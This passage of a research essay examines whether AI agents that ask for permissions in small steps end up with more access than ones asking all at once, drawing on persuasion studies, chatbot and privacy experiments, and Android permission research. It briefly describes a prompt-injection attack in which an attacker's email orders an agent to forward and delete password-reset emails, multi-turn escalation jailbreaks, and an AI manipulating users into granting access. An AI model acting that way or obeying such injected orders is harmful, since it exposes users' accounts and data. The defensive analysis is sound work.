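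Cialdini and colleagues demonstrated the door-in-the-face technique in 1975. When they asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, 16.7% agreed. When they first asked for two years of weekly volunteering, which everyone refused, 50% then agreed to the zoo trip. Only 25% agreed when students heard about both options together and could choose. The psychologists attributed this to *reciprocal concessions*, in which the requester appears to give way, so the other person feels she should too.

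Genschow, Westfal and colleagues ran the replication mentioned earlier, *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (2021), with 410 people on the University of Cologne campus. The original had 72 students. People who had refused the extreme request agreed to the small one more often than people who heard only the small one. They also agreed more often than people who first got a similarly small request, so simply asking twice doesn't explain the result. Genschow and colleagues see this as support for reciprocal concessions. Daniel O'Keefe and Marianne Figge (1997) argue instead that people feel guilty about refusing a good cause and agree to the smaller request to feel better.

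Timing helps to tell door-in-the-face from foot-in-the-door. When Arnie Cann, Steven Sherman and Roy Elkes (1975) asked people to hand out 15 road-safety brochures immediately after they had refused a bigger favour, nearly 90% agreed, compared with 62% of controls. After a delay of seven to ten days, only half agreed. Door-in-the-face also stops working when a different person makes the second request. It therefore works best when the same person asks again without delay, the conditions under which foot-in-the-door failed for Chartrand and colleagues. An agent that asks again immediately after a refusal meets both conditions.

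However, meta-analyses find that door-in-the-face is weaker for commercial requesters than for charities, and an assistant usually belongs to a company. It can also backfire if people object to what the requester wants. In 2002, Magdalena Paska asked drivers to sign a petition against separate parking spaces for disabled people, and 37.5% signed. When she first asked other drivers to help collect signatures, they all refused, and only 12.5% then signed the petition. Similarly, an assistant that begins by asking for access to everything might make a privacy-conscious user wary.

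In the *low-ball* technique, the requester gets a yes on good terms and then makes the terms worse. Cialdini and colleagues observed it among American car salesmen in the 1970s. A salesman offers a very low price, and the customer takes a test drive and decides to buy. Many customers buy the car even after learning that the price is no longer available.

A user might agree to let an assistant send email if she can confirm each message. She connects her account and spends half an hour writing instructions. The assistant then tells her that it can't ask for confirmation when it sends scheduled messages. If she goes ahead, she has accepted worse terms for a grant she had already decided on. With foot-in-the-door, by contrast, she first grants access to her calendar, which is useful by itself, and she can keep that grant while refusing access to her email.

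### More than two requests

Nearly all of these studies use only two requests, whereas an agent may make dozens. In 1981, Morton Goldman, Christopher Creason and Cynthia McCall made two requests before the target request instead of one, and reported that this increased compliance further. That suggests the effect can accumulate, at least from one earlier request to two. It doesn't show what happens after ten, when the user might be more committed or just annoyed.

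In an experiment by Nicolas Guéguen and colleagues (2013), a young woman asked men in the street to take home a 45-item survey about food. When she asked directly, 30% agreed. Other men first answered eight quick questions about odd jobs at home. Some were asked mostly about things like installing a solar water heater, so most of their answers were no, and 60% of them agreed to the survey. Among men whose answers were mostly yes, 83% agreed.

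This result is some evidence against the prediction that an unrelated request straight after another should gain nothing. The same woman made both requests without a pause, and food has nothing to do with odd jobs. One possible explanation is that the long survey continued the short one, since both involved answering questions. Dolinski suggests that saying yes repeatedly also makes it easier to say yes again. If so, the effect should disappear by the next day, though this needs a separate test. This explanation differs from habituation, because a man can listen carefully to each question and still be more ready to say yes. Dolinski also points out that the experiment had no group whose answers were neither yes nor no. Guéguen and colleagues did not report how many men sent the survey back.

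In the 1960s, Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell participants to give another person electric shocks. The shocks, which were fake, rose in thirty steps of 15 volts, from 15 to 450. Most participants went all the way to 450. Steven Gilbert suggested in 1981 that the small steps may partly explain this, since someone who has just given 135 volts has little reason to refuse 150. He wondered what would have happened if Milgram had asked for a severe shock at the start.

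Milgram's results can't answer that, because all his participants faced the same series of gradually increasing shocks. *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, by Grzyb and Doliński, calls this sequence "multiple foot-in-the-door" and describes the technique as highly effective, but acknowledges that nobody had yet shown that it explains Milgram's results. One of the two studies it cites for the technique's effectiveness, *Compliance in the foot-in-the-door technique as a function of issue similarity* (Seligman, Miller and colleagues, 1976), tested whether the two requests must concern the same issue, so it is weak support for a claim about long sequences. *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience* (Grzyb and Doliński, 2020) later addressed Gilbert's question in two studies. *Doubting the power of prestige* (Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues, 2025) found levels of obedience close to Milgram's among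 people recruited online, but it varied the setting and the stated purpose, not the size of the steps.

Even if small steps do matter in Milgram's laboratory, their effect would be hard to separate from the authority of the experimenter, who told participants to continue when they hesitated. A permission prompt involves no such person. Milgram's steps were also closely connected, since a single requester asked for slightly stronger shocks as part of the same task, without a pause. A coding agent that asks to run one more command in the same project follows a similar pattern. The assistant that moves from a calendar to a payment card over several weeks doesn't, because its requests are further apart and each one gives it a new kind of power.

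## Requests made by computers, chatbots and robots

In the experiments that established the foot-in-the-door effect, a person made the requests. Users may not care whether they look consistent to a machine such as an AI agent. Some explanations of the effect don't depend on who asks. For example, a user can want to finish a task that a program started. Other explanations, such as the feeling that it is someone else's turn to do a favour, seem to require that a person makes the request.

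The difference between a request from a computer and one from a person may be smaller than it sounds. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people apply social rules to computers even though they know computers have no feelings. For instance, people are polite to computers and respond to their flattery.

### A petition and then a donation

*Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001) reports an early test of the foot-in-the-door technique online. The experimenters picked 1,008 people at random from email lists and invited them to a website that raised money for a humanitarian organisation. One group was asked to sign a petition and then to donate, while the control group went straight to the donation page. Signing the petition first made people more likely to agree to donate.

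*Tell me more, tell me more* (Fleming, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) cites donation rates from a web experiment with this design, very probably the same one. After a petition, 4.9% of visitors donated, compared with 1.6% of those who saw no petition. The rate tripled, but only about 3 more people in every 100 donated. If the groups were equal in size, that is an *r* of about .09, at the bottom of the range in the 1980s meta-analyses. The donation also helped a good cause, which Dillard and colleagues thought was necessary for the technique to work.

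A charity's website mostly delivers a request from people, and visitors know this. A chatbot is closer to an AI agent because the request comes up in conversation with the program itself.

### The bank's chatbot

For an online experiment, researchers built a customer-service chatbot for a bank. They recruited German participants through Facebook groups and told them to ask the chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States. After answering, the chatbot asked some participants to rate the conversation from one to five stars, and then to fill in a questionnaire that took five to seven minutes. It asked the others only to fill in the questionnaire.

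The researchers also varied how human the chatbot seemed. The human-like version called itself Alex, spoke in the first person, asked users how they were and whether they had used a chatbot before, and reacted to their answers. The table shows the share of people who agreed to fill in the questionnaire.

| Chatbot | Questionnaire request only | Star rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 77% |
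| Human-like | 84% | 95% |

Giving a rating first appears to have raised agreement by 14 percentage points for the plain chatbot and 11 for the human-like one, close to the 13 in Burger's review. The second request continued the first, and commitment to a task should also help in such sequences. The researchers concluded that people who got the rating request were more than twice as likely to agree, but their figure of 2.5 is an odds ratio. For the plain chatbot, the agreement rate was only about 1.2 times as high with the rating request as without it.

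The exclusions are a bigger problem. Of the 308 people who started, the researchers analysed 153. They removed 32 who didn't finish, 97 who failed a check on whether they had noticed features of the conversation, four who found the experiment unrealistic, and 22 who had declined to give a star rating. Those 22 all came from the groups that got the rating request, so removing them biases the comparison, just as leaving out the women who refused the soap survey would have biased the 1966 experiment.

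Suppose that the four groups were of similar size and that anyone who refused to pick a star rating would also refuse the questionnaire. Counting the 22 people who refused the rating as refusals lowers agreement in the rating groups from about 86% to about two thirds, below the roughly 74% among the controls. The rating also shows no benefit if only people who agreed to it are counted. A fair comparison would then drop the uncooperative people from the control groups too, and agreement among the remaining controls would be above 90%, compared with about 86% in the rating groups. For the rating to have helped at all, roughly a third of the 22 would have had to agree to the questionnaire after refusing the rating. In Freedman and Fraser's first experiment, none of the women who refused the small request agreed to the larger one.

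The experiment is therefore poor evidence that the foot-in-the-door effect works for chatbots, although it doesn't rule the effect out. It is better evidence that the human-like version got more agreement. Among people who got only the questionnaire request, that version raised agreement by 21 points, and the 22 removals didn't affect the comparison. But this chatbot seemed human partly because it started by asking two easy questions. A question like "How are you?" is also a tiny request, so the human-like version may have contained a small foot-in-the-door sequence.

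The researchers expected the star rating to matter more to people who felt some human contact in the conversation. They found no sign of this and suggested that people wanted to be consistent for their own sake rather than to impress the chatbot. But with 153 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Robotics researchers have also reported a foot-in-the-door effect when a robot makes the requests in conversation. Others have considered using several small robots to persuade a person by approaching her one after another, at different times and places. People tend to resist when the same requester immediately asks for more, so a company could try to avoid this resistance by having a different AI agent make the next request. Nobody knows whether users would see two programs from one company as two requesters.

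### Selling the same facts twice

Answering a questionnaire takes a few minutes. Disclosing personal information is closer to granting an agent access, since the person gives up some privacy and can't easily get it back.

In their first experiment, Fleming and colleagues had 27 people, mostly of student age, answer 67 personal questions on topics such as height, phone number, views on abortion and sexual fantasies. One to three days later, the participants came to a laboratory and decided how many of their answers to sell. They went through the list from least to most intrusive and stopped at the first item they wouldn't sell. Each item sold raised their chance of winning £5. They believed the answers they sold would appear on a public website for two weeks, though the researchers never published them. They then made the same decision again for another two weeks and another possible £5.

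On average, participants sold 38.7 items the first time and 43.0 the second. In a second experiment, conducted online with hypothetical sales, the number sold also increased, and participants' concern about privacy didn't change. Fleming and colleagues think this helps explain the *privacy paradox*, the gap between how much people say they worry about privacy and how little they do to protect it.

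Neither increase is a foot-in-the-door effect in the usual sense. The second request was the same size as the first, and the laboratory study had no control group that heard only the second request. People may have felt easier about a decision they had already made once. They also had less to lose, since someone who thinks her opinions on immigration will be public for two weeks gives up less by agreeing to two more. The laboratory result is still relevant to permission prompts, because agents often repeat a request and an earlier disclosure can make the next one seem like less of a loss.

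### Intrusive questions first or last

In Moon's *Intimate Exchanges* (2000), people were more likely to reveal intimate facts to a computer interviewer when it first gave some information about itself, and when its questions progressed gradually from superficial to intimate. This supports the idea that small steps lead people to disclose more. A second experiment suggested that such an exchange also affects how people behave in later interactions.

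Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2011), in *The Impact of Relative Standards on the Propensity to Disclose*, found the opposite order effect in surveys. People revealed more when the questions went from most to least intrusive than in the reverse order. The explanation is that people judge a question by comparing it with the ones before it. A question about income, for example, may seem harmless after one about cheating on a partner but nosy after one about favourite foods. They also found that the order changed how intrusive people thought the questions were, and that the effect of the order changed when people were thinking about privacy from the start.

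Asking the most intrusive survey question first resembles the door-in-the-face technique, but that technique requires the person to refuse the first request. Even if a respondent answers the first question, the later ones seem mild by comparison.

The result counts against a simple rule that small first requests always lead to more disclosure, but it doesn't directly test the foot-in-the-door effect. People asked the most intrusive question first are in effect a target-only control group, while people asked it last have already answered the milder questions. The effect concerns only the difference between these groups' answers to that question, whereas total disclosure also includes the milder questions, which seem less intrusive when they come later. People could therefore disclose more in total when questions start intrusive, even if a gradual build-up got more of them to answer the most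 intrusive one.

People seem to disclose more when sign-up forms request information gradually. *Foot-in-the-door Mechanisms for Increasing Information Disclosure Online* (2026) reports two field experiments on sign-up, one with a financial technology company and the other in a Facebook community for university alumni. Disclosure rose when the least private items came first, and also when the items were spread over several pages.

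The most likely reason for the conflict is that a sign-up form is a single task that the person wants to finish. An intrusive question on the first page can make her leave. If it comes on the last page, she has already entered her other details and needs to give only one more answer to get the account. Survey respondents have less reason to reach the end, so they may be influenced more by how the questions compare with each other. This explanation would fit the finding that a first request helps most when the second continues the same task.

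The studies also compared different orders. Acquisti and colleagues compared increasing with decreasing intrusiveness. *User Behaviors, User Engagement, and Consequences*, a conference paper on the same two sign-up mechanisms, compared an increasing order with a non-increasing one, which need not start with the most intrusive item. A decisive experiment would ask the same questions, in both orders, in a survey and a sign-up form.

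Acquisti and colleagues also found that people revealed more after learning that earlier respondents had made sensitive disclosures. A permission prompt with the line "Most people allow this" might therefore lead people to grant access more often, even without a smaller request first.

### One page or several

Of these experiments, the comparison between one page and several pages comes closest to the question about AI agents. A single page shows the person everything the company wants, much like an all-at-once control, while several pages show it bit by bit. People disclosed more with several pages, which suggests that they give more when they can't see the total.

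Other explanations are possible. A long page looks like more work than a short one, so some people may leave to avoid the effort rather than to protect their privacy. Others may continue because they have already completed two pages and don't want to waste that work. The company gets more data in either case, but only some of these explanations mean people gave away information they would have refused if they had seen the whole list.

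Sign-up forms also differ from an agent's permissions in ways that could make asking in steps more or less effective. A form is finished in minutes, while an agent's requests may come over weeks, giving users time to forget earlier ones or learn how well the agent works. Entering a date of birth in a form discloses a single fact, whereas granting access to an inbox also lets the agent read mail that arrives later.

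Conversation makes it easier to ask for things in steps. Adam and Benlian, in *From web forms to chatbots*, note that websites are replacing forms with chatbots to get users to disclose more. A form can show all its fields together, but a chatbot usually asks for one item at a time, so a company that switches may turn one request into a series without deciding to use a persuasion technique.

### No experiment yet on AI agents' permission requests

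No published experiment appears to have compared an AI agent that asks for permissions one at a time with one that asks for them all at once, or to have tested a foot-in-the-door sequence with an assistant based on a large language model. The bank's chatbot ran on IBM's Watson Assistant, which worked out what a user wanted and chose a suitable answer. A language model writes its own sentences, so it can fit a request to what the user has just said and make it in the middle of a task. In principle, that should make small steps work better than they did for the bank's chatbot, but this is only a prediction.

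Security researchers also use "foot-in-the-door" for a technique in which a person starts with a harmless request to a language model and escalates in small steps until the model produces something it would have refused if asked directly. The technique's success rate measures how well the model holds to its restrictions over a long conversation, so it is not evidence about whether people will grant an agent more access.

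## What it means that users would refuse if asked all at once

An experiment that compared an AI agent asking for access in steps with one asking for everything at once would not measure the foot-in-the-door effect. Both this experiment and a foot-in-the-door experiment involve a small request followed by larger ones, but they measure different things, and one can find a large difference where the other finds none.

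### Two comparisons

A foot-in-the-door experiment compares how many people agree to request B after a request for A with how many agree to B when it is the only request. For an agent that requests permissions A, B and C one at a time, the question is how the chance that a user ends up granting all three compares with the chance that she would grant them in a single request. Estimating the second chance requires an *all-at-once control*, a group that gets one request for all three permissions.

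In the 1966 survey experiment, asking for the survey and the visit together would probably have produced about the same acceptance rate as asking for the visit alone, because answering a few questions about soap adds almost nothing to the burden of the visit. Every woman in the survey group who agreed to the visit had also agreed to the survey, so the share who accepted the visit is also the share who accepted both. That share is about 31 points higher than under either alternative, although the figure for asking all at once is a guess.

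An assistant's earlier requests matter because the access they give it can make later requests riskier. A user might give a payment card to a program that can do nothing else, but refuse it to one that also reads her mail and writes to her friends. The share of users who would grant the card alone is therefore a poor estimate of the share who would grant all three permissions at once.

Two invented examples show how the foot-in-the-door effect can differ from the gain from asking in steps rather than all at once. Suppose the same 60% of users would grant calendar access, email access and the card when asked for each separately, whatever the assistant had asked for before. The foot-in-the-door effect is then zero, but if only 30% would accept all three in one request, asking in steps doubles the number of users who grant everything. Now suppose 28% of users grant email access when it is the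 only request, while 35% grant calendar access and then email access when asked in that order, a foot-in-the-door effect of 7 points. If 45% would accept both in one request, because an assistant that handles mail and appointments is more useful than one that handles only mail, fewer users grant both when the company asks in steps.

Each user can be tested in only one condition, so an experiment can only set limits on how many users would grant in steps what they would refuse all at once. If 59% of the stepwise group end up granting everything and 40% of the control group accept the single request, at least 19% of users would do this. The figure could be as high as 59%, if everyone who would accept the single request would stop partway through the steps. Equal rates in the two groups wouldn't prove that there are no such users.

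### Five steps at 90%

An assistant that asks for permissions one at a time gets all of them only if the user agrees every time. If 90% of users accept the first of five requests, and 90% of those who accept each request also accept the next, 59% (0.9⁵) accept all five. A company that asks this way would get full access from fewer users than a competitor that asks for everything on the first screen and gets a yes from 65%.

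In general, let *p₁* be the share of users who accept the first request, *p₂* the share of those who accept the second, and so on to *pₙ*. Let *q* be the share who accept everything in one request. Asking in steps yields more full sets only if

*p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ > q*.

The table gives the rate that every step would need, if all the steps had the same one, to match a given all-at-once rate.

| Accept everything in one request | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
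|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 72% | 85% |
| 50% | 71% | 87% | 93% |
| 80% | 89% | 96% | 98% |

A high approval rate for single prompts is weak evidence that companies get more access by asking in steps. Even at the 97.1% approval rate among Kiro's users, 24 separate requests would all succeed only about half the time if each answer were independent of the others.

A user's answers to successive requests usually aren't independent, because people differ. Suppose half of all users accept anything, while each of the others has an 80% chance of accepting any given request. Then 90% of users accept the first request. Reluctant users drop out along the way, so 94% of those who reach the fifth request accept it. In total, 66% of users accept all five, compared with 59% if every user had a 90% chance of accepting each one. A company that saw its approval rate rise from 90% to 94% might conclude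 that each yes had made the next one easier, although nobody's willingness changed in this example.

Partial grants matter as well as full sets. If each request has a 90% chance of acceptance and the assistant stops asking after the first refusal, users grant an average of 3.7 of the five permissions. If 65% accept all five at once and the rest grant nothing, the average is 3.25. The stepwise company therefore gets more access overall, even though fewer of its users grant every permission. A fair test would also compare both groups on the same date, because stepwise users need weeks to reach the fifth request, and by then some users who were asked all at once may have withdrawn part of what they granted.

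### A user who keeps count

Under certain conditions, asking in steps can't lead a user to a total she would have refused. Suppose she can rank the sets of permissions by how much she would like to live with each. Write *S₀* for no permissions, *S₁* for the calendar, *S₂* for the calendar and reading email, and so on up to *S₅*, which is everything. Four things have to be true:

- Her ranking is stable, so it doesn't change between requests.
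- It is transitive. If she likes *S₂* at least as much as *S₁*, and *S₁* at least as much as *S₀*, then she likes *S₂* at least as much as *S₀*.
- At each request she compares everything she would have granted after a yes with everything she has granted already.
- If she says no, she keeps what she has.

Such a user accepts the first request only if she likes *S₁* at least as much as *S₀*, and the second only if she likes *S₂* at least as much as *S₁*. If she accepts all five, then *S₅ ≥ S₄ ≥ S₃ ≥ S₂ ≥ S₁ ≥ S₀*, where ≥ means "likes at least as much as". By transitivity, *S₅ ≥ S₀*, so she likes the total at least as much as granting nothing. The all-at-once request is a choice between *S₅* and *S₀*, so she would have no reason to refuse that either.

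The converse is false, because a user may prefer *S₅* to *S₀* and still never reach it in steps. If an assistant can read her mail but not answer it, she may feel exposed without being helped, and so rank *S₂* below *S₁*. If she judges each request without looking ahead, she will stop after granting calendar access, even though she would have accepted all the permissions at once. A population of such users would accept the single request at least as often as they would reach the same total in steps.

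If an experiment found that clearly more users granted the full set of permissions when asked step by step, at least some of those users must not have met one of the conditions. Their preferences may have changed, they may have learned something new or failed to consider earlier grants, turning back may have become worse than never starting, or their preferences may never have been transitive. These explanations call for very different reactions, since learning something new puts a user in a better position to choose, while losing track of earlier grants puts her in a worse one.

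### Losing count, and permissions that are worse together

Economists call judging linked choices one at a time *narrow bracketing*, and assessing the consequences of all the choices together *broad bracketing*. *Choice Bracketing*, a review by Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999), found that people often bracket narrowly when they could easily bracket broadly.

The *AD/BC Problem*, from Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, shows how judging choices separately can leave people with less money. People choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and at the same time between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most take the sure gain and gamble on the loss, which together give them a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they turned down add up to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing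 $750, which is $10 better either way.

In *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2020) measured how common narrow bracketing is. Their subjects invested in risky assets, divided money between two strangers, or shopped for goods whose value the experimenters had fixed. Some decisions came in two parts, and only the sum of the two parts counted. Narrow bracketing best described 74% of the subjects and broad bracketing 13%. In the shopping experiment, the narrow bracketers earned an average of $1.34 less on the two-part decisions.

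Those subjects could see both parts at once and only had to add them. A user whose assistant asks for her calendar in March and her bank card in May has a harder task, so she should fail to consider the requests together at least as often. This is an inference, and she might take more care over her bank card than a subject takes over a dollar. In a follow-up by Ellis and Freeman, prompting subjects to examine both parts led more of them to look, but barely changed the rate of broad bracketing. Showing a user her earlier grants next to the new request may therefore not be enough to make her weigh them together.

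Forgetting earlier permissions doesn't always harm a user. Suppose she gives each permission a score, positive if its usefulness outweighs its risk, and a set of permissions is worth the sum of their scores. If she accepts only permissions with positive scores, her total is positive even if she forgets what she has already granted. Her total can become negative only if permissions are worth less together than the sum of their separate scores. For example, suppose reading her mail scores +2 and sending mail scores +1, but granting both adds a risk of 6. If she judges them separately, she accepts both and ends up at −3. If she takes the first into account when considering the second, she sees that it would take her from +2 to −3 and refuses it.

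AI agents do have permissions of this kind. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes three capabilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. As in the attack that Bhargava of Descope described, the attacker sends a message containing orders for the agent. In Willison's example, the attacker tells the assistant to forward the owner's password-reset emails and then delete them.

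The assistant with the five requests has this full combination once the third is granted. Reading email had already given it private data and, since anyone can write to the user, hostile text. Even two grants may be enough if the assistant can also use the web. Willison points out that a program can leak data by loading an image from an attacker's site or by offering its user a link to click. So an assistant that can't send mail is safe from this attack only if it has no other way to send data out.

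An agent that can read the inbox and open web pages could reset a user's password without sending any mail. It could request a reset link from a shop, follow it and choose a new password. Bhargava told Tom's Guide that agents were already resetting passwords their users hadn't expected them to touch, though he gave no specific example.

Workplace permissions and agent add-ons can also look safe separately but be risky together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can't open sensitive data itself but can approve someone else's access to it. A reviewer who checks the agent's own permissions one by one will find nothing wrong. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) describes a similar problem with agent skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent a task. One skill's clean audit report can make a risky action by another look legitimate,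 so neither skill has to contain the whole attack.

Some companies could avoid the problem by writing rules about combinations of permissions. Under the example policy in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), if an agent would otherwise be able both to read the database and to send email outside the company, the system removes its permission for outside email. The paper calls an agent with all three of Willison's capabilities "unconditionally exploitable". That is too strong, since Willison says only that an attack has a very good chance of working, and he notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases he had collected. But those fixes don't protect people who combine tools from different makers, and a user answering a permission prompt can't see which defences are in place.

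Benefits can combine as well as risks. Reading mail and sending mail are each of limited use, but together they let an assistant handle a whole correspondence. Combining permissions can therefore make the all-at-once request more or less attractive than its parts. Whether granting access in steps leads users to give too much or too little depends on whether they are worse at seeing the combined risks or the combined benefits.

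### The other ways the answers can differ

Preferences can change for as little as an hour, because people give more weight to a reward as it gets closer. *Dynamic Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) describes how someone who prefers a large later reward to a small early one may switch when the small one is within reach, and regret it soon afterwards. A user might prefer on Sunday evening to keep her card away from any program, then hand it over on Thursday when her train leaves in forty minutes and the assistant offers to buy the ticket. By Friday she may have changed her mind back, but a standing permission stays in force. Under incremental authorization, she gets each request when its reward is closest, whereas a single request for everything on the first day would come when all the rewards are some way off.

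Slower changes in a user's preferences may last. If self-perception works as Bem thought, a user who keeps saying yes may come to see herself as relaxed about privacy. She may then view the same set of permissions more favorably than she did in the first week, even though the assistant hasn't changed and she has learned nothing about its risks.

New information, such as two months of accurate drafts, changes the user's estimate of the assistant but not her goals. New information may also be false. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) advises people who set permissions to account for the possibility that a highly capable AI system will manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. A confident explanation of why a task needs the card would be enough to persuade a user who can't check it.

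The proof's fourth condition, that a user who says no keeps what she has, fails if backing out becomes worse after she starts. Suppose the user rates an assistant that only reads at +2, compared with 0 for having none. Over a month she moves all her appointments and contacts into it. The company then withdraws the read-only version. Leaving now means a weekend of work and a copy of her mail on someone else's servers, which she rates at −4. She rates letting the assistant send mail at −1, so it is sensible for her to say yes, but she ends up worse off than if she had never installed it. The philosopher John Broome finds the same structure in the story of Abraham, whom God tells to sacrifice his son. Turning back at the foot of the mountain is worse than never setting out, because by then the son's trust in his father has suffered. When an agent's permissions are hard to revoke, as Michael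 and Roesner found with Claude Cowork, its users are already partly in this position after a single grant.

The last possibility doesn't require any change, ignorance or forgetting. Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that passes electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to take the money. Yet he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000 however much he is paid, because setting 1,000 is agony. His preferences are circular, and following them one step at a time takes him to a setting he finds unacceptable.

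The assistant's five requests are probably too few and too distinct to fit Quinn's puzzle. A coding agent's list of approved commands is a closer match, since one more harmless-looking command never seems to matter, but two hundred of them may let the agent do almost anything. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer the puzzle by treating such cases as *vague projects*, which have no definite point of completion. Keeping one's affairs private looks like such a project, because no single grant of access ends one's privacy. A user who only asks whether the next grant would end her privacy will always answer no, so she needs to set a stopping point some other way.

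### Three users who might refuse

"Users would refuse if asked for everything at once" has at least three meanings. It may mean that a user would have refused on day one, before she had tried the assistant. It may mean that the same user would refuse now if shown the full list of what she has granted. Or it may mean that a well-informed user would refuse, knowing how the assistant behaves and what its permissions allow in combination. The three answers can differ, and comparing them gives a clue to what happened between day one and now.

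| Day one | Now, shown the full list | Well informed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | The assistant earned her trust |
| Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | She lost count |
| Refuses | Accepts | Refuses | Her attitude changed, or she doesn't know the combined risk |
| Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | She learned from using it that she had agreed too quickly |

A control group asked for all the permissions at once, before using the assistant, shows only what people would accept on day one. If that group refused more often than the group asked step by step, it would show that many new users refuse access that others come to accept. It wouldn't show that those others would refuse the same access if asked for all of it now, or that they should.

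The argument for listening to the day-one user is that the company hasn't yet had a chance to influence her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what an AI system should aim for when it can change what a person wants. In its example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who wants more. Each showing scores −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his new ones. If the system counts his reaction at each moment, three showings score −100, +100 and +100, for a total of +100, so the system gains by converting him. Similarly, a company that measures success by how content users are with their current permissions would have an incentive to make them less concerned about access, whether or not the access was good for them.

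But users know the least about the assistant on day one. Carroll and colleagues also show the problem with a system that serves only a person's initial preferences. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will steer him back to conspiracy theories whenever he begins to lose interest. A rule that always upheld day-one refusals would likewise stop a user from granting more access when she had good reasons to change her mind.

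The user who sees the full list of permissions she has granted knows more than she did at each step, has to live with the grants, and is easy to ask whether she approves. But her approval may be a product of the steps themselves. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler proposed judging "nudges" by whether people think themselves better off. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein admits that some people would be content with whatever they got. In his example, Mary prefers a cheap health plan after her employer or insurer enrols her in it automatically, but she would prefer an expensive plan if she had started with that one. The economist Robert Sugden thinks this undermines the test. According to *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), an outline of his reply, preferences that depend on the context can't be used to decide which context to adopt. If a user would be happy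 with two permissions after one sequence of prompts and five after another, her happiness is no reason to choose either sequence.

In hard cases, Sunstein also suggests finding out directly how well people fare, or looking at what informed people typically select when they have to make an active choice. Relying on informed users is attractive for permissions because few users know about the lethal trifecta, and the rest don't understand what they are agreeing to. But nobody can interview the fully informed version of a user. Sugden doubts that people have stable inner preferences that better information would reveal. Carroll and colleagues make the related point that treating any set of preferences as "privileged" requires someone to decide which set is right. A security engineer deciding what a well-informed user would want will tend to assume she shares the engineer's fears.

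Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter test, which accepts an AI system's influence only if every version of the person prefers the result to having no system. Under this test, a set of permissions would pass if the day-one user, the present user and the well-informed user all preferred it to granting nothing. Permissions that pass are hard to object to. But the test is so cautious that it may often allow nothing, and an assistant that deserved its access would fail if a badly informed day-one user preferred to grant nothing.

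For most purposes the present user should have the most authority, provided she sees the full list, reads in plain words what the permissions allow in combination, and can drop any of them without losing the rest. She is then a real person close to Sunstein's ideal of an informed, active chooser. Her answer is less decisive if it depends on how she came to grant access. Suppose two groups have used the same assistant for two months, one after granting access in steps and the other after a single request, and both now see the same list. If the stepwise group keeps five permissions and the other keeps two, both are in Mary's position, and asking either group again won't help. Someone would then have to compare the hours the assistant saved each group, the messages it sent wrongly, and the money it lost.

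## Permission growth and repeated prompts in mobile apps

Smartphone users have been asked for permissions both all at once and one at a time. Until 2015, Android, the operating system on most smartphones, showed users a single list of permissions when they installed an app, and they had to accept the whole list or give up the app. Android 6, released that October, let them install an app without granting any sensitive access, then asked for each kind of access when the app first needed it.

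According to *Delaying Informed Consent* (2019), Google gave developers three years to adapt to the change because Android ran on so many different devices. During that time, some apps still asked for permissions at installation, while others on the same phone asked at the moment of use. Apple had made a similar change to iOS, the iPhone's operating system, in 2012 and required every app to follow it.

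### Accepting the whole list

In autumn 2011, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed 25 others in a coffee shop for *Android Permissions* (2012). Of those surveyed, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Because people tend to exaggerate how careful they are, the researchers also asked the 25 interviewees to find and install a coupon app, without mentioning privacy, and watched whether they looked at the permissions. After excluding one person who had never installed an app unaided, they found that four of the remaining 24 looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but didn't look, and ten didn't know it was there.

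Reading the permission list didn't help much either. In a quiz about what permissions allow, only 8 of 302 people got all three questions right. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card as knew it let the app place calls. Even Felt and colleagues discovered only after writing the quiz that any app could view and edit the photo library without permission, which changed the right answer to their question about the camera.

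These results are evidence against the idea that people would refuse an agent that asked for everything at once. If only about 17% of people look at a permission list, its contents can deter at most that many, and at least about 83% will not be put off. By the inequality in the previous section, an app that made five separate requests would need users to grant more than 96% of them to get the full set from as many people. Few people seem to have refused in practice. More than half of the survey respondents claimed to have turned down an app over its permissions, but only five of the 25 people in the coffee shop could describe doing so.

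Still, someone who taps past a list of permissions hasn't judged the total. Her acceptance means that she wanted the app and nothing stopped her. An experiment with AI agents would have the same problem, since people in a control group who accept all the permissions in one request may not have read it. The experimenter would have to check what they remembered of the list before treating their acceptance as informed.

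For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues modified Android to record every time an app used a permission, and gave phones running this version to 36 people for a week. The apps used permissions 27 million times, or more than 100,000 times per person per day. In three quarters of cases, the person had no sign that the app was running, most often because the screen was off.

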